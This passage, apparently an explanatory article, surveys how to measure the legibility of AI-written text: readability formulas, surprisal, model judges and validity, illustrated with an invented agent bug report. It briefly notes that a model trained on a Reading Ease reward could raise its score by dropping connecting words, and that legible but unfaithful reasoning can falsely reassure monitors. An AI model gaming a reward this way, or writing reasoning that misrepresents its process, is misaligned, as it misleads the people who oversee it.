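# How easily people can understand AI-written text, and how to measure it

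## What legibility means and what can be measured

In research on AI, legibility is how easily a text's intended readers understand it correctly. (In typography, it means how easily the eye tells letters apart.) A language model, the kind of system behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a passage in which every sentence is true and still leave readers with the wrong idea of what happened. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, describe a widespread sense that AI text has recently become harder to follow. They add that researchers have paid little attention to whether the peculiarities of AI prose make it harder to understand.

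People read AI-written text in four main forms: answers to questions, summaries of documents they may never have opened, reports from agents, and reasoning text. Agents are models that act through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, and they report on a job after finishing it. In the coding sessions that Clark and colleagues collected, for example, a simulated user asks a model to find and fix the bugs in a public code repository, and the model then reports what it did. Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer. Many users skip it, but researchers and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer, or to catch a model that is planning something harmful.

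### One report in two versions

Suppose an agent has examined a program and found a fault. Its report could read:

> The guard is gated on the stale flag. The retry path swallows it.

Or it could read:

> The program checks whether its saved data is out of date. When that check fails, the program tries again and never reports the error.

The pair is invented, but its opaque wording is based on real examples. *Compile by Training* (2026) describes "Claudish", an informal name for the prose style of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which uses gate metaphors and compounds ending in "-gated". Clark and colleagues list "is_file() swallows that and returns False" as an example of odd verb choice.

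A programmer can decode the opaque version. A guard is a condition that must hold before a piece of code runs, a flag is a stored yes-or-no value, stale data is out-of-date data, and code that "swallows" an error catches it without reporting it. The report defines none of these terms. It also leaves out the error, and its final "it" grammatically refers to the guard or the flag. Opaque style means wording like this, which is grammatical but hard to follow because it is compressed, uses undefined terms or leaves out connections.

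Two questions can show whether a reader has understood:

1. Would someone using the program learn that the error had happened? (No.)
2. What does the program check? (Whether its saved data is out of date.)

A reader of the opaque version can answer the question about the check with "the stale flag", which repeats the wording without showing that they understood it, so whoever marks the answers has to require an explanation in other words. In the plain version, "fails" could mean that the data turned out to be old or that the check itself broke down, but this ambiguity doesn't affect the answer to either question.

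### Reader, text and task

How legible the opaque version is depends on who is reading it. *Reading for Understanding* (2002) makes this point about reading in general. The RAND Reading Study Group (RRSG), which wrote it as part of drawing up a research agenda on reading for the U.S. Department of Education, defines comprehension as involving a reader, a text and an activity. The activity includes the reader's purpose and the results of reading. A text becomes too difficult when too much of its vocabulary, structure and content fails to match what the reader already knows.

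Legibility depends on the reader and the task as well as the text. The engineer who wrote the retry code may understand the opaque version at a glance. A product manager deciding whether to release the program gets almost nothing from it, but would understand enough to forward the report to the right engineer. Anyone who gives a text a single legibility score has therefore assumed a particular reader and task, usually without naming them.

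Standards for human writing rest on the same idea. ISO's *Plain language* (2023), the final draft of an international standard, defines plain language as communication so clear that intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. It gives more weight to readers' success than to "mechanical measures such as readability formulas". For reasoning text, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define the reader as a person with the same language abilities as the user who prompted the model. They give clear reasoning in Chinese the lowest score if the question was in English.

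Comprehension is what a reader has understood, as shown by their answers, recall or actions. The reader's own opinion of how well the reading went doesn't count. RRSG distinguishes the exact wording that a reader retains from the ideas in the text and from the mental model that the reader builds. A reader who answers "the stale flag" has retained the wording, but to say whether a user would learn of the error, they need a mental model of the program that includes who sees its messages.

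### Correctness, pleasantness, checkability and faithfulness

Four other properties are easy to confuse with legibility, and studies of AI text sometimes use one word for several of them.

Correctness is whether the claims in a text are true. "The program reports every error to its user" would be a perfectly legible but false sentence about the invented program. In the definition of legibility, "correct understanding" means correctly grasping what the text asserts, whether or not it is true. Emmons and colleagues apply the same rule to reasoning text, which can earn full marks for legibility even if the reasoning is confused or reaches a dead end.

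Pleasantness is how much a reader likes the text. It often goes along with clarity, and ISO reports that readers prefer plain language. But a reader can like a text for its warm tone and tidy headings while misunderstanding the content, or dislike a blunt list of faults that is clear.

Checkability is how reliably a reader can tell from a text whether its claims are right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, gave it a formal definition at OpenAI, for a model that solves problems and a verifier that judges the solutions. Write *v* for the verifier's score, where 1 means "certainly correct" and 0 "certainly wrong". The definition has two conditions:

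- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful model's solution is correct and *v* = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem, and for any model of the same family, including one that is trying to deceive, *v* = 0 whenever the solution is wrong.

No real verifier meets both conditions perfectly, so the team looked for one that accepts most correct solutions and few deceptive ones. They call this property legibility, though they concede that their definition may not cover everything people want the word to mean. The invented pair shows why ease of understanding and ease of checking need separate names. The plain version is easy to understand but hard to check, because it gives no file name, line number or error log.

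Even when an AI's answer cites a source, readers may still need to check how the source supports it. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) asked four commercial systems for a fictional company's quarterly revenue, with the company's report as the source. One system repeated the figure of $847.2 million exactly, another rounded it to "over $847 million", and another treated "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing. The document supported all the answers, but they leave readers with different things to verify. The researchers note that readers rarely have the time or expertise to audit every claim.

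Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computed. A model might reach an answer by a shortcut and then write out a textbook derivation that any student could follow, which would be legible but unfaithful. This distinction matters to people who monitor models, because a clear account of the wrong process can falsely reassure them. Emmons and colleagues point out that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, since nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a chain of reasoning. They instead score legibility and coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the same answer.

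### Measurements, from the text to the reader

Researchers have seven kinds of measurement to choose from. The list starts with those furthest from any reader.

1. Surface counts record things like words per sentence and syllables per word, and a readability formula is an equation that turns such counts into an estimate of difficulty. The opaque version averages 6.5 words per sentence and the plain one 12, so sentence length favours the wrong text.
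2. Predictability measures use a language model to estimate how probable each word is after the words before it. The usual unit is surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability: with logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. "Swallows" is a surprising word after "the retry path", at least outside writing about code.
3. In model ratings, a language model acts as judge and rates how easy the text is to read. Emmons and colleagues give their judge a scale from 0, totally unintelligible, to 4, totally understandable.
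4. For reader ratings, people give their own opinion of how easy the text is. Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, went through the reasons behind people's ratings of 90 explanations by GPT-4. Wording came up most often, but raters also went by the use of examples and by the stage of schooling at which they would expect the topic.
5. Reading time comes from a clock or an eye-tracker. Difficult wording tends to slow people down, but a reader who gives up also finishes early. Total time would mislead for the invented pair, as the plain version has nearly twice as many words; time per word is fairer.
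6. Comprehension answers come from questions like the two above, which a researcher marks against a key.
7. Success at checking or acting is the closest measurement to what the text is for. A researcher might hand the reader the report and the program's code and ask whether the report is right, or ask the reader to repair the fault. Kirchner and colleagues recorded how accurately people judged solutions under time pressure, and described this as only one of many ways to measure legibility to humans. Kirby (2003), in *Developing an R&D Program to Improve Reading Comprehension*, a summary of RRSG's proposals, likewise asked for tests that cover what readers can do with a text as well as what they know afterwards.

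Researchers' choice of measure depends largely on how much time and money it takes. Counts, surprisal and model ratings need no human reader, so a computer can produce them for thousands of texts. A comprehension test needs participants, good questions and someone to mark the answers. Clark and colleagues use one of the less expensive methods, counting constructions that earlier experiments tied to slow or difficult reading. The counts are good evidence about the texts but only indirect evidence about their readers.

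### Validity

Any of these scores may have little to do with how well people understand a text. A score is valid if it tracks what people use it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine the validity of 445 published tests of language models. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the test was valid. Readability is also a contested concept. Belem and colleagues note that some researchers use the word for surface difficulty, while others include how coherent the text is or how much information it carries.

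Bean and colleagues distinguish several kinds of validity, which sentence length can help illustrate. Sentence length has face validity as a measure of difficulty because long sentences look harder to read. It lacks content validity, which requires a measure to cover every important aspect of its target, because counting words doesn't detect undefined terms or missing connections. It would have predictive validity if it predicted how well readers later do on real tasks, and convergent validity if it agreed with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity requires that a score not track something other than its target. Ratings of clarity are more likely than sentence length to fail this requirement. If they rise when a text merely becomes friendlier, they are partly measuring pleasantness.

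Comprehension tests also have validity problems, most obviously that readers can answer from prior knowledge. An experienced programmer may guess that a retry hides the error without understanding the report. For tests of models, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring background knowledge separately and allowing for it, and this applies here too. With the invented pair, a researcher could put both questions to a group that has read neither version, and count only the improvement over that group's score.

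A score's name is a poor guide to its validity. Belem and colleagues tested two scores from the same family, one called "readability" and the other "professionalism", which reflects how much expertise a text demands. Of everything they tested against human judgments, the readability score had the worst average rank, while the professionalism score came close to the top. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found that most of eight common readability metrics correlate poorly with people's judgments of plain-language summaries. The best language model they tried reached a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement, which leaves roughly two-thirds of the variation in the judgments unexplained. Because those judgments are reader ratings, even a score that matched them perfectly could not be relied on to measure comprehension until someone had shown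 that the ratings track it.

### Two kinds of training

How an assistant writes depends partly on how its developers trained it. The model first learns from a large amount of text, mostly written by people. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which each output the model writes receives a numerical reward and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

In human-feedback training, the reward is based on what people prefer. People compare outputs for the same request and pick the better one. No team could rate every output during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. This training rewards clarity to the extent that raters prefer clear text and notice when they haven't understood. Their preferences also depend on tone, apparent correctness and length; earlier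 research that Clark and colleagues cite found that this training rewards longer outputs. Among the seven measurements, human-feedback training pushes a model towards better reader ratings, which may or may not come with better comprehension.

In verifiable-reward training a program checks the answer, and no person's opinion enters. The program may run tests on a piece of code or compare a number with the known solution. The grader that Kirchner and colleagues used for school mathematics gives 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't, so on that signal alone a clear derivation and a baffling one earn the same. Developers can add other terms. In their own training experiment Clark and colleagues varied two of them, and in outline the reward then becomes

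reward = correctness − λ × length − β × drift.

The λ term is a length penalty that reduces the reward for each token, or unit of text, the model writes. Drift is how far the model's word choices have moved from those it made before this training, so a larger β keeps its style closer to the original. Suppose an agent earns its reward when its repair of the invented program passes a set of tests, and its written report counts towards the length. Both versions of the report would earn the same reward for correctness, but the opaque one would lose less to the length penalty because it has 13 words and the plain one has 24.

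## Readability formulas

Most readability formulas estimate difficulty as a US school grade. Grade 1 is for six-year-olds, grade 12 is the last year of high school, and grades 13 to 16 are years of college. On the invented agent report, the best-known formula scores the opaque version better, as the length penalty does. How designers built these formulas, and what they left out, helps explain why.

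### From test results to an equation

Designers of most formulas began with passages whose difficulty someone had already measured on readers, and then looked for an equation that would predict that difficulty from counts. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation Of New Readability Formulas*, did this for the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. They tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools and worked in four steps:

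1. Each person took a standard reading test, which gave their own reading level as a school grade.
2. Each then received nine of 18 passages from Navy manuals, with every fifth word missing, and tried to fill the gaps. Researchers call this a cloze test.
3. The team graded each passage by finding the reading level at which half the readers filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. Earlier research had found a cloze score of 35 to 40% comparable to 75% on multiple-choice questions.
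4. Regression, a statistical method for finding the best-fitting weights, gave an equation that predicts those grades from words per sentence and syllables per word.

The equation is now known as the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level. Sentence length and syllables per word both contributed to the fit. In a related formula, which the team recalculated from the same data using letters per word instead of syllables, word length alone explained 30.9% of the variation between passages, and adding sentence length raised this to 54.4%.

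In Kincaid and colleagues' own results, the new Flesch-Kincaid equation came within one grade of the readers' result on only five of the 18 passages, although they describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade. Its average miss was about two grades, even though the team had fitted it to these same passages. It put a passage about rope construction at grade 11.8, while the readers' results put it at 16.1. It put a passage on when to salute at 9.3, while the readers' results put it at 5.8, presumably because people in the Navy already knew the rules.

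The designer of a formula also has to decide how much a reader must understand before the text counts as suitable. McLaughlin (1969), in *SMOG Grading*, used 390 short passages from a set of published reading lessons for schools. Each lesson came with questions and a table showing pupils' average reading grade by the number of questions they answered correctly. McLaughlin used the grade of the pupils who answered every question correctly, whereas earlier designers had required only 50 or 75%. Partly for this reason, SMOG grades are generally two grades higher than those from the Dale-Chall formula. Grades from different formulas are therefore not directly comparable.

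The school data were rough. The publishers had tested "thousands" of children, but they read the grades off smoothed curves. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall, who used the same lessons for their own formula, complained of "serious deficiencies" in them. McLaughlin still thought the lessons were the best standard available. He estimated that his simplified formula would come within one and a half grades of the correct grade about two-thirds of the time.

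### Five formulas and their hard words

In the equations below, W is the number of words, S the number of sentences and Y the number of syllables. The Flesch-Kincaid equation comes from Kincaid and colleagues. Belem and colleagues give the equations for Reading Ease and SMOG. The equations for Gunning Fog and Dale-Chall follow the versions in *Classroom AI* (2026), a study of language models as teachers for particular school grades.

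| Formula | Equation | What counts as a hard word |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease | 206.835 − 1.015 × (W ÷ S) − 84.6 × (Y ÷ W) | No cut-off: every extra syllable lowers the score |
| Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level | 0.39 × (W ÷ S) + 11.8 × (Y ÷ W) − 15.59 | No cut-off: every extra syllable raises the grade |
| SMOG | 1.043 × √(P × 30 ÷ S) + 3.1291, where P is the number of hard words | Any word of three or more syllables, counted again each time it appears |
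| Gunning Fog | 0.4 × (W ÷ S + H), where H is the percentage of hard words | A word of three or more syllables, with exceptions |
| Dale-Chall | 0.1579 × D + 0.0496 × (W ÷ S), plus 3.6365 if D is above 5, where D is the percentage of hard words | Any word missing from a list of about 3,000 that most fourth-graders know |

Unlike the other formulas, Reading Ease gives higher scores to easier text. Scores of 90 to 100 mean very easy reading, and scores of 0 to 30 mean very difficult reading.

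Some of the exceptions in Gunning Fog require human judgment. According to a University of North Carolina summary, the person counting long words should skip proper nouns, familiar jargon, easy combinations such as "newsletter", and verbs that reach three syllables only through an ending like "-ing". A program can handle the endings, but whether jargon is familiar depends on the reader, so automatic scoring may well treat jargon differently from a careful hand count.

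SMOG combines word length and sentence length differently from the other four formulas. McLaughlin argued that the two interact, so that a small change in either affects a hard passage by a different amount than an easy one, and he therefore wanted to multiply them. Counting the long words in a fixed number of sentences achieves this without any multiplication, because the count rises both when words get longer and when sentences do. His simplified version for hand use counts the words of three or more syllables in 30 sentences and adds 3 to the square root of that count.

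Two scores with the same name may come from different equations, so anyone comparing grades across papers has to check the equations first. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* (2024) gives a Gunning Fog formula that counts words of more than seven letters as hard and divides the number of hard words by the number of sentences instead of using their percentage. For a text of 100 words in five sentences, with ten words that are hard under both definitions, the usual formula gives grade 12 and the variant gives 8.8. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) gives a variant of Dale-Chall that adds 3.6365 to every text's score, however few hard words the text has.

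### Scoring the invented report

The opaque version of the report reads: "The guard is gated on the stale flag. The retry path swallows it." It has 13 words, 2 sentences and 16 syllables, so it averages 6.5 words per sentence and 1.23 syllables per word.

- Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × 6.5 − 84.6 × 1.23 ≈ 96
- Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × 6.5 + 11.8 × 1.23 − 15.59 ≈ 1.5

The plain version reads: "The program checks whether its saved data is out of date. When that check fails, the program tries again and never reports the error." It has 24 words, 2 sentences and 32 syllables, which gives 12 words per sentence and 1.33 syllables per word.

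- Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × 12 − 84.6 × 1.33 ≈ 82
- Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × 12 + 11.8 × 1.33 − 15.59 ≈ 4.8

These scores put the opaque version at a first- or second-grade reading level and the plain version at about fifth grade. Gunning Fog also rates the opaque version as easier, at 2.6 compared with 4.8 for the plain one. SMOG gives both versions its minimum score of 3.1 because neither contains a word of three or more syllables.

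Nearly two-thirds of the gap in Flesch-Kincaid grade comes from sentence length. The plain version has longer sentences because it contains information that the opaque one leaves out, including what the program checks, what happens when the check fails, and that nobody hears about the error. Words such as "whether" and "when" connect these facts and lengthen the sentences. The rest comes from syllables per word. "Program", "data" and "error" have two each, while "guard", "stale", "flag" and "path" have one.

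Non-programmers get lost at those four short words because they are everyday words used in a technical sense. A formula that counts syllables doesn't account for meaning. A word list does little better, since it records only spellings. If "flag" and "swallow" are on the list, Dale-Chall counts them as easy in any context.

The pair is also far too short for any of these scores to be trustworthy. Replacing the full stop in the middle of the opaque version with a semicolon turns two sentences into one and raises its Flesch-Kincaid grade from 1.5 to 4.0. In the plain version, changing "error" to "exception" adds one three-syllable word and raises SMOG from 3.1 to 7.2. In a 13-word text, a single word missing from the Dale-Chall list makes up 7.7% of the words, which is enough to add 3.6365 to the score. McLaughlin asked for 30 sentences, typically about 600 words, and found that predictions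 from smaller samples were much less accurate. An agent's closing message is often shorter than that. The ranking of the pair is therefore not evidence about AI text in general, but its cause would still be present in a longer report in the same style.

### What formulas show about AI-written text

*Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (Alsadhan, 2026) compared human writing with the output of six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Medium, LLaMA 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Jais, a model built for Arabic. For the English part, each model wrote 1,000 tweets for each of ten emotions, expressing the emotion without naming it. The human texts came from four public collections of short texts labelled by emotion. Alsadhan calculated each formula once over a whole collection because scores for single tweets would have varied too much.

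| Source | Reading Ease | Gunning Fog | Dale-Chall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 72.1 | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 92.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 81.3 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Jais | 78.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA | 82.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Mistral | 85.5 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

Text from all six models scored as easier to read than text written by people on every formula. The study also covered Arabic, but only for expressions of personality. Alsadhan didn't calculate readability scores for the Arabic text because the formulas were designed for English, and their weights can't be relied on in a language with different word structure.

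Alsadhan concludes that the models favour accessibility and fluency over complexity, but the scores support a narrower conclusion, because some of the difference between the AI and human texts may be punctuation. A Fog score of 3.6 means that the average sentence length and the percentage of hard words add up to 9, so DeepSeek's sentences averaged nine words at most. The AI tweets had a median length of 17 tokens, which suggests that DeepSeek typically wrote at least two complete sentences per tweet. For the human texts, the same sum is 24.5. People often leave full stops out of tweets, and a program would then count everything up to the next full stop as one sentence.

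Dale-Chall shows the widest gap, and much of it comes from a constant in the formula. Dale-Chall adds 3.6365 to a text's score if enough of its words are missing from a list of familiar words. The human texts had enough of these words to receive the constant, but GPT-4o's didn't. If every text received it, GPT-4o would score about 4.6 instead of 1.0, and the human score would stay at 8.5.

The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Anyone asked for a tweet about everyday life is likely to write short sentences. *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control* asked models for explanations at four levels, from college down to sixth grade, expressed as Reading Ease scores of 30, 50, 70 and 90. Scores obtained this way partly measure how well a model follows instructions. The models in Alsadhan's comparison date from before spring 2025, so it doesn't cover the newer assistants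 that people accuse of writing opaquely.

Readability formulas are useful for health information because patients vary widely in education and a misunderstanding can hurt them. *PRECISE Framework* (2024) used a GPT model to rewrite radiology reports for patients and assessed readability with Reading Ease, Gunning Fog and the Automated Readability Index, which uses characters instead of syllables. It used three formulas because a text can score well on one and badly on another.

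Readability formulas suit radiology reports better than coding agents' reports because medical jargon consists largely of long words. In an invented example, "No radiographic evidence of acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" has 24 syllables in seven words and a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 28, while "The X-ray shows no new problem in the heart or lungs" has a grade of 2.6. The exact grades are not meaningful for texts this short, but the order is right. Programming jargon tends to use short everyday words, such as "guard", "flag", "path" and "gate", so a formula that gives an opaque radiology report a high grade will give an opaque report on a bug fix a low one. AI text can therefore score as harder than human text in one genre and easier in another, even when the writers explain themselves equally well.

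### Writing to the formula

Formulas become less reliable once writers have to reach a particular score. *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982) reports that two-thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents had made a formula score the standard, and that the armed forces were increasingly including such scores in their specifications for manuals. A writer can meet such a requirement just by shortening words and sentences, which researchers call writing to the formula.

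Splitting sentences is the easy way. The plain version of the invented report could become:

> The program checks its saved data. It may be out of date. That check can fail. The program tries again. It never reports the error.

This version has 25 words, 5 sentences and 32 syllables. Its grade falls from 4.8 to 1.5, the same as the opaque version's, but it is a worse report. Without "whether", readers have to guess that the check is about the age of the data. Without "when", the program seems to try again every time.

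Swapping in shorter words also improves the score. Changing "never reports the error" to "never flags the fault" lowers the original plain version's score from 4.8 to 3.8. A programmer may not mind, but a reader who has just learned that a flag is a stored value now has to work out that "flags" means something else here. The sentence has become more opaque even though its score improved.

When Kincaid and colleagues built the Flesch-Kincaid formula, they noted that a writer can easily cut sentences in two, whereas word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. This was one argument for formulas that count only words, but they kept sentence length because it improved the prediction on their passages. In Duffy and U'Ren's rewritten passages, cutting the average sentence from 21.3 words to 9.8 lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 7.3, while replacing about a quarter of the content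 words with easier ones lowered it only to 10.1.

George Klare, a readability researcher, accepted that writing to the formula is useless but defended a more careful practice, in which the writer looks for familiar, concrete words, which are usually short, and uses the formula only as feedback. Duffy and U'Ren doubted that this was enough. They followed the practice in their own rewriting, taking easier words from lists of common vocabulary and adding connecting words where the story needed them. With both changes the grade level fell to 5.5, but across five experiments Navy recruits understood hardly any more, except for weaker readers who had to answer from memory.

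Their explanation is that short words and sentences accompany clear writing but do little to cause it. A conscientious writer picks simple words and also organises the material, gives examples and marks the transitions. A formula fitted to finished texts therefore uses simple words as a proxy for that other work. The recruits answered fewer questions correctly on original passages with higher grade levels, with a correlation of −0.70 in one experiment, so the formula predicted difficulty reasonably well until someone deliberately changed the word and sentence lengths. The argument is strong, but the correlation is rough because it rests on only eight passages.

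A developer who added Reading Ease to a model's training reward would face the same problem, because the model can raise its score more easily by dropping "whether" and "when" than by explaining a bug well.

### Screening large collections

Despite these faults, formulas can assess far more text than tests with readers can for the same money. Duffy and U'Ren, who recommended against using formulas to control writing, report an estimate that the US Navy had 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year. Nobody could test personnel on that many pages. Expert judges weren't a good substitute, because they disagreed about which texts were easy to understand.

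Formulas are also fast and repeatable. McLaughlin needed about nine minutes to grade a 600-word sample by hand. Reading Ease scores calculated by hand were less consistent than those of other formulas. Kincaid and colleagues cite a test-retest reliability of 0.79, against 0.96 for an older version of Fog, and attribute this to the formula's awkward arithmetic. A program removes that source of error and gives the same text the same score every time, but two programs may disagree if they split sentences or count syllables differently.

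Some questions need little more than a readability score. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) applied Reading Ease, SMOG and a third formula to website privacy policies from 1996 to 2021, where the genre stays roughly constant but the style can change. DuBay (2004), in *The Principles of Readability*, describes a study that used SMOG on 107 sets of instructions for installing children's car seats. The instructions averaged a tenth-grade reading level, too hard for an estimated 80% of American adults. The researchers didn't assess design or organisation, and they didn't need to in order to give this kind of safety warning. The Harvard School of Public Health similarly recommends SMOG as a quick way to spot problems in drafts and compare health materials. It gives eighth grade or lower as a common goal for general audiences.

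In cases like these, a bad score is more informative than a good one. Long sentences full of long words are hard for many readers, even if the text is otherwise good. A good score only rules out that difficulty, and only if the text is ordinary prose whose writer wasn't aiming at the formula. A company could reasonably run a formula over thousands of its assistant's answers to patients and send the worst-scoring ones to an editor. The same method would miss unclear sentences in its coding agent's reports, such as "The retry path swallows it", which scores well because it is short and uses short words.

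## Predictability scores, model judges and their agreement with readers

Unlike a syllable count, a word's surprisal depends on which word the writer chose and on what came before it:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ p(*w* | the words before *w*)

A language model supplies the probability p, and each halving of p adds one bit of surprisal. If the model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. To score a whole text, they usually average the surprisals of its words.

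Suppose a small general-purpose model gave these values to one opaque sentence and one plain one. The numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Surprisal of each word, in bits | Average |
|---|---|---|
| The retry path swallows it. | 2, 10, 3, 9, 2 | 5.2 |
| The program never reports the error. | 2, 6, 5, 5, 1, 2 | 3.5 |

The 9 bits for "swallows" mean that the model gave it a probability of one in 512. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. Perplexity is about 37 for the opaque sentence and 11 for the plain one. A perplexity of 37 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 37 equally likely words.

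### Surprisal and reading time

Psycholinguists use surprisal because people tend to spend longer on words they didn't expect. To test this, researchers record how long readers spend on each word and fit a statistical model that predicts those times from simple facts such as the word's length and position. They then add surprisal and see how much the predictions improve. Oh and Schuler (2022) did this in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, using two collections of English reading data. In one, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace, word by word. In the other, an eye-tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials.

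Each halving of a word's probability seems to add roughly the same reading time, whether the probability falls from one in two to one in four or from one in 512 to one in 1,024. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, by Klein, Berzak and colleagues, cites evidence for this logarithmic relationship from several collections of reading data.

Part of the effect comes from rare words, which are slow to read in any context and also hard to predict. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), word frequency alone appears to explain much of what surprisal explains. "Retry" would therefore have some of its 10 bits of surprisal in any sentence.

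### Better models, worse predictions

Early studies found that the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its surprisal predicted reading times. Oh and Schuler found the reverse when they compared 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Within each family, the smallest model predicted reading times best and the larger ones did worse. They tested this trend for each family on two collections of reading-time data, and five of the six results were statistically significant.

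They then found that the larger models' surprisal was too low for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names, so the predicted reading times were too short. The statistical model compensated by predicting times that were too long for function words such as conjunctions. Surprisal was probably too low because large models have been trained on so much text that they can predict names no ordinary reader would expect.

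Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, offer a way to reconcile this with the early studies. For most models of contemporary size, surprisal predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and less well after that. Even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is well past that point. Their earlier paper cites an estimate of 15 billion tokens for its training data.

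*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) showed that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times more poorly even when researchers filtered the test stories out of the training data, so the effect does not depend on the models having seen the stories. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same effect for brain activity.

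The pattern has exceptions. In *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026), the second-smallest GPT-2 model consistently beat the smallest on OneStop, a large eye-tracking collection released in 2025. Klein and colleagues, using an extended version of OneStop, found that model size matters less when comparing two versions of the same text. They took surprisal from 32 models, with perplexities from about 8 to 49. Across that range, their fitted lines imply that the correlation with time spent on words differs by about 0.25 when the texts differ in content, but by only about 0.11 when each text is compared with its own simplified version. A poor choice of model therefore matters less for an editor choosing between two drafts than for someone ranking unrelated documents.

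### Predictable but incomprehensible

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is under a particular model, and a reader may find different words predictable. Suppose a second model, trained on huge numbers of coding sessions, assigns 5 bits to "retry" and 2 to "swallows". The opaque sentence's average falls from 5.2 bits to 2.8. If the plain sentence stays at 3.5, the opaque one now scores as easier, although it is no easier for the reader.

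Official prose can also be predictable to a model without being plain. *Glitter* (Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková, 2025) describes a tool built to help public authorities write more clearly. It colours each word by how well a model predicted it and shows the model's five most likely words for each position. In a sample administrative decision, phrases such as "submit all required documentation within the prescribed time limits" were highly predictable to GPT-2, although a writer could put them more plainly. The team argues that such models were trained on far more legal and bureaucratic text than the citizens who receive these letters have read. They suggest treating long runs of very predictable words as a warning sign of legal boilerplate.

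If *Glitter* is right, text can be hard to understand at both ends of the scale, because high surprisal marks unfamiliar words and very low surprisal marks formulaic phrases that only insiders understand. The evidence for the claim about low surprisal is thin, since *Glitter* is a demonstration with a limited manual evaluation and the team didn't test whether readers misunderstood the predictable passages.

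Simplified text can also score as less predictable. Klein and colleagues compared sentences from English Wikipedia with their counterparts in Simple English Wikipedia and found that average surprisal was slightly higher in the simple ones (5.98 bits against 5.91). These pairs are a poor test, though, because earlier researchers found that in about half of them the sentences were mismatched or the Simple English one was no simpler.

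### Setting up a model judge

A model judge can assess things that surprisal doesn't measure, such as whether a text explains its terms.

Studies have used different scales. Klein and colleagues tried a school grade from 1 to 12 and a score from 1 to 100, each with and without advice to consider sentence structure, organisation, vocabulary and overall clarity. Cachola and colleagues used a scale from 1, for text that requires expert background knowledge, to 5, for text the general population can read. Their best prompt also told the model to assume an adult reader and to use its own judgment instead of a readability formula.

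The simple way to get a score from a model is to take the rating it writes. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If a model puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4, the simple method records 3, while the weighted average is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. This separates texts that would otherwise tie, and it improved agreement with human labels on all 14 of the paper's datasets.

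They also gave the judge the human annotators' scale, with a definition of each level, for the seven datasets where this was possible. Agreement improved on five, with especially large gains in Russian, French and Hindi, but fell slightly on the other two, both in English.

Without these refinements, the judges were no better than older methods. Grossman and Chen's agreement figures averaged 0.595 for a plain judge, 0.599 for the best formula on each dataset and 0.592 for a score built from word predictability and sentence length. These figures are correlations for 11 datasets and the proportion of correct choices between two texts for the other three. An earlier study had found GPT-4 clearly better than formulas, but on only one dataset. The methods also differed widely on some datasets. On sentences from medical texts, the plain judge reached 0.74 and the best formula 0.47, which fits the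 idea that a judge helps most where technical terms make a text hard. A weighted combination of a refined judge and a formula averaged 0.74 over all 14 datasets.

### Reasoning and worked examples

Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested whether model judges improve if they reason before answering or see labelled examples first. They used five open models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and tested them on three collections of English texts and one of Slovene schoolbooks. The models had to name the level that teachers or publishers had assigned to each text, such as a school grade or an age band.

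They compared four ways of getting an answer:

- Direct: the model gives only a level.
- Native reasoning: a model trained to reason does so before answering.
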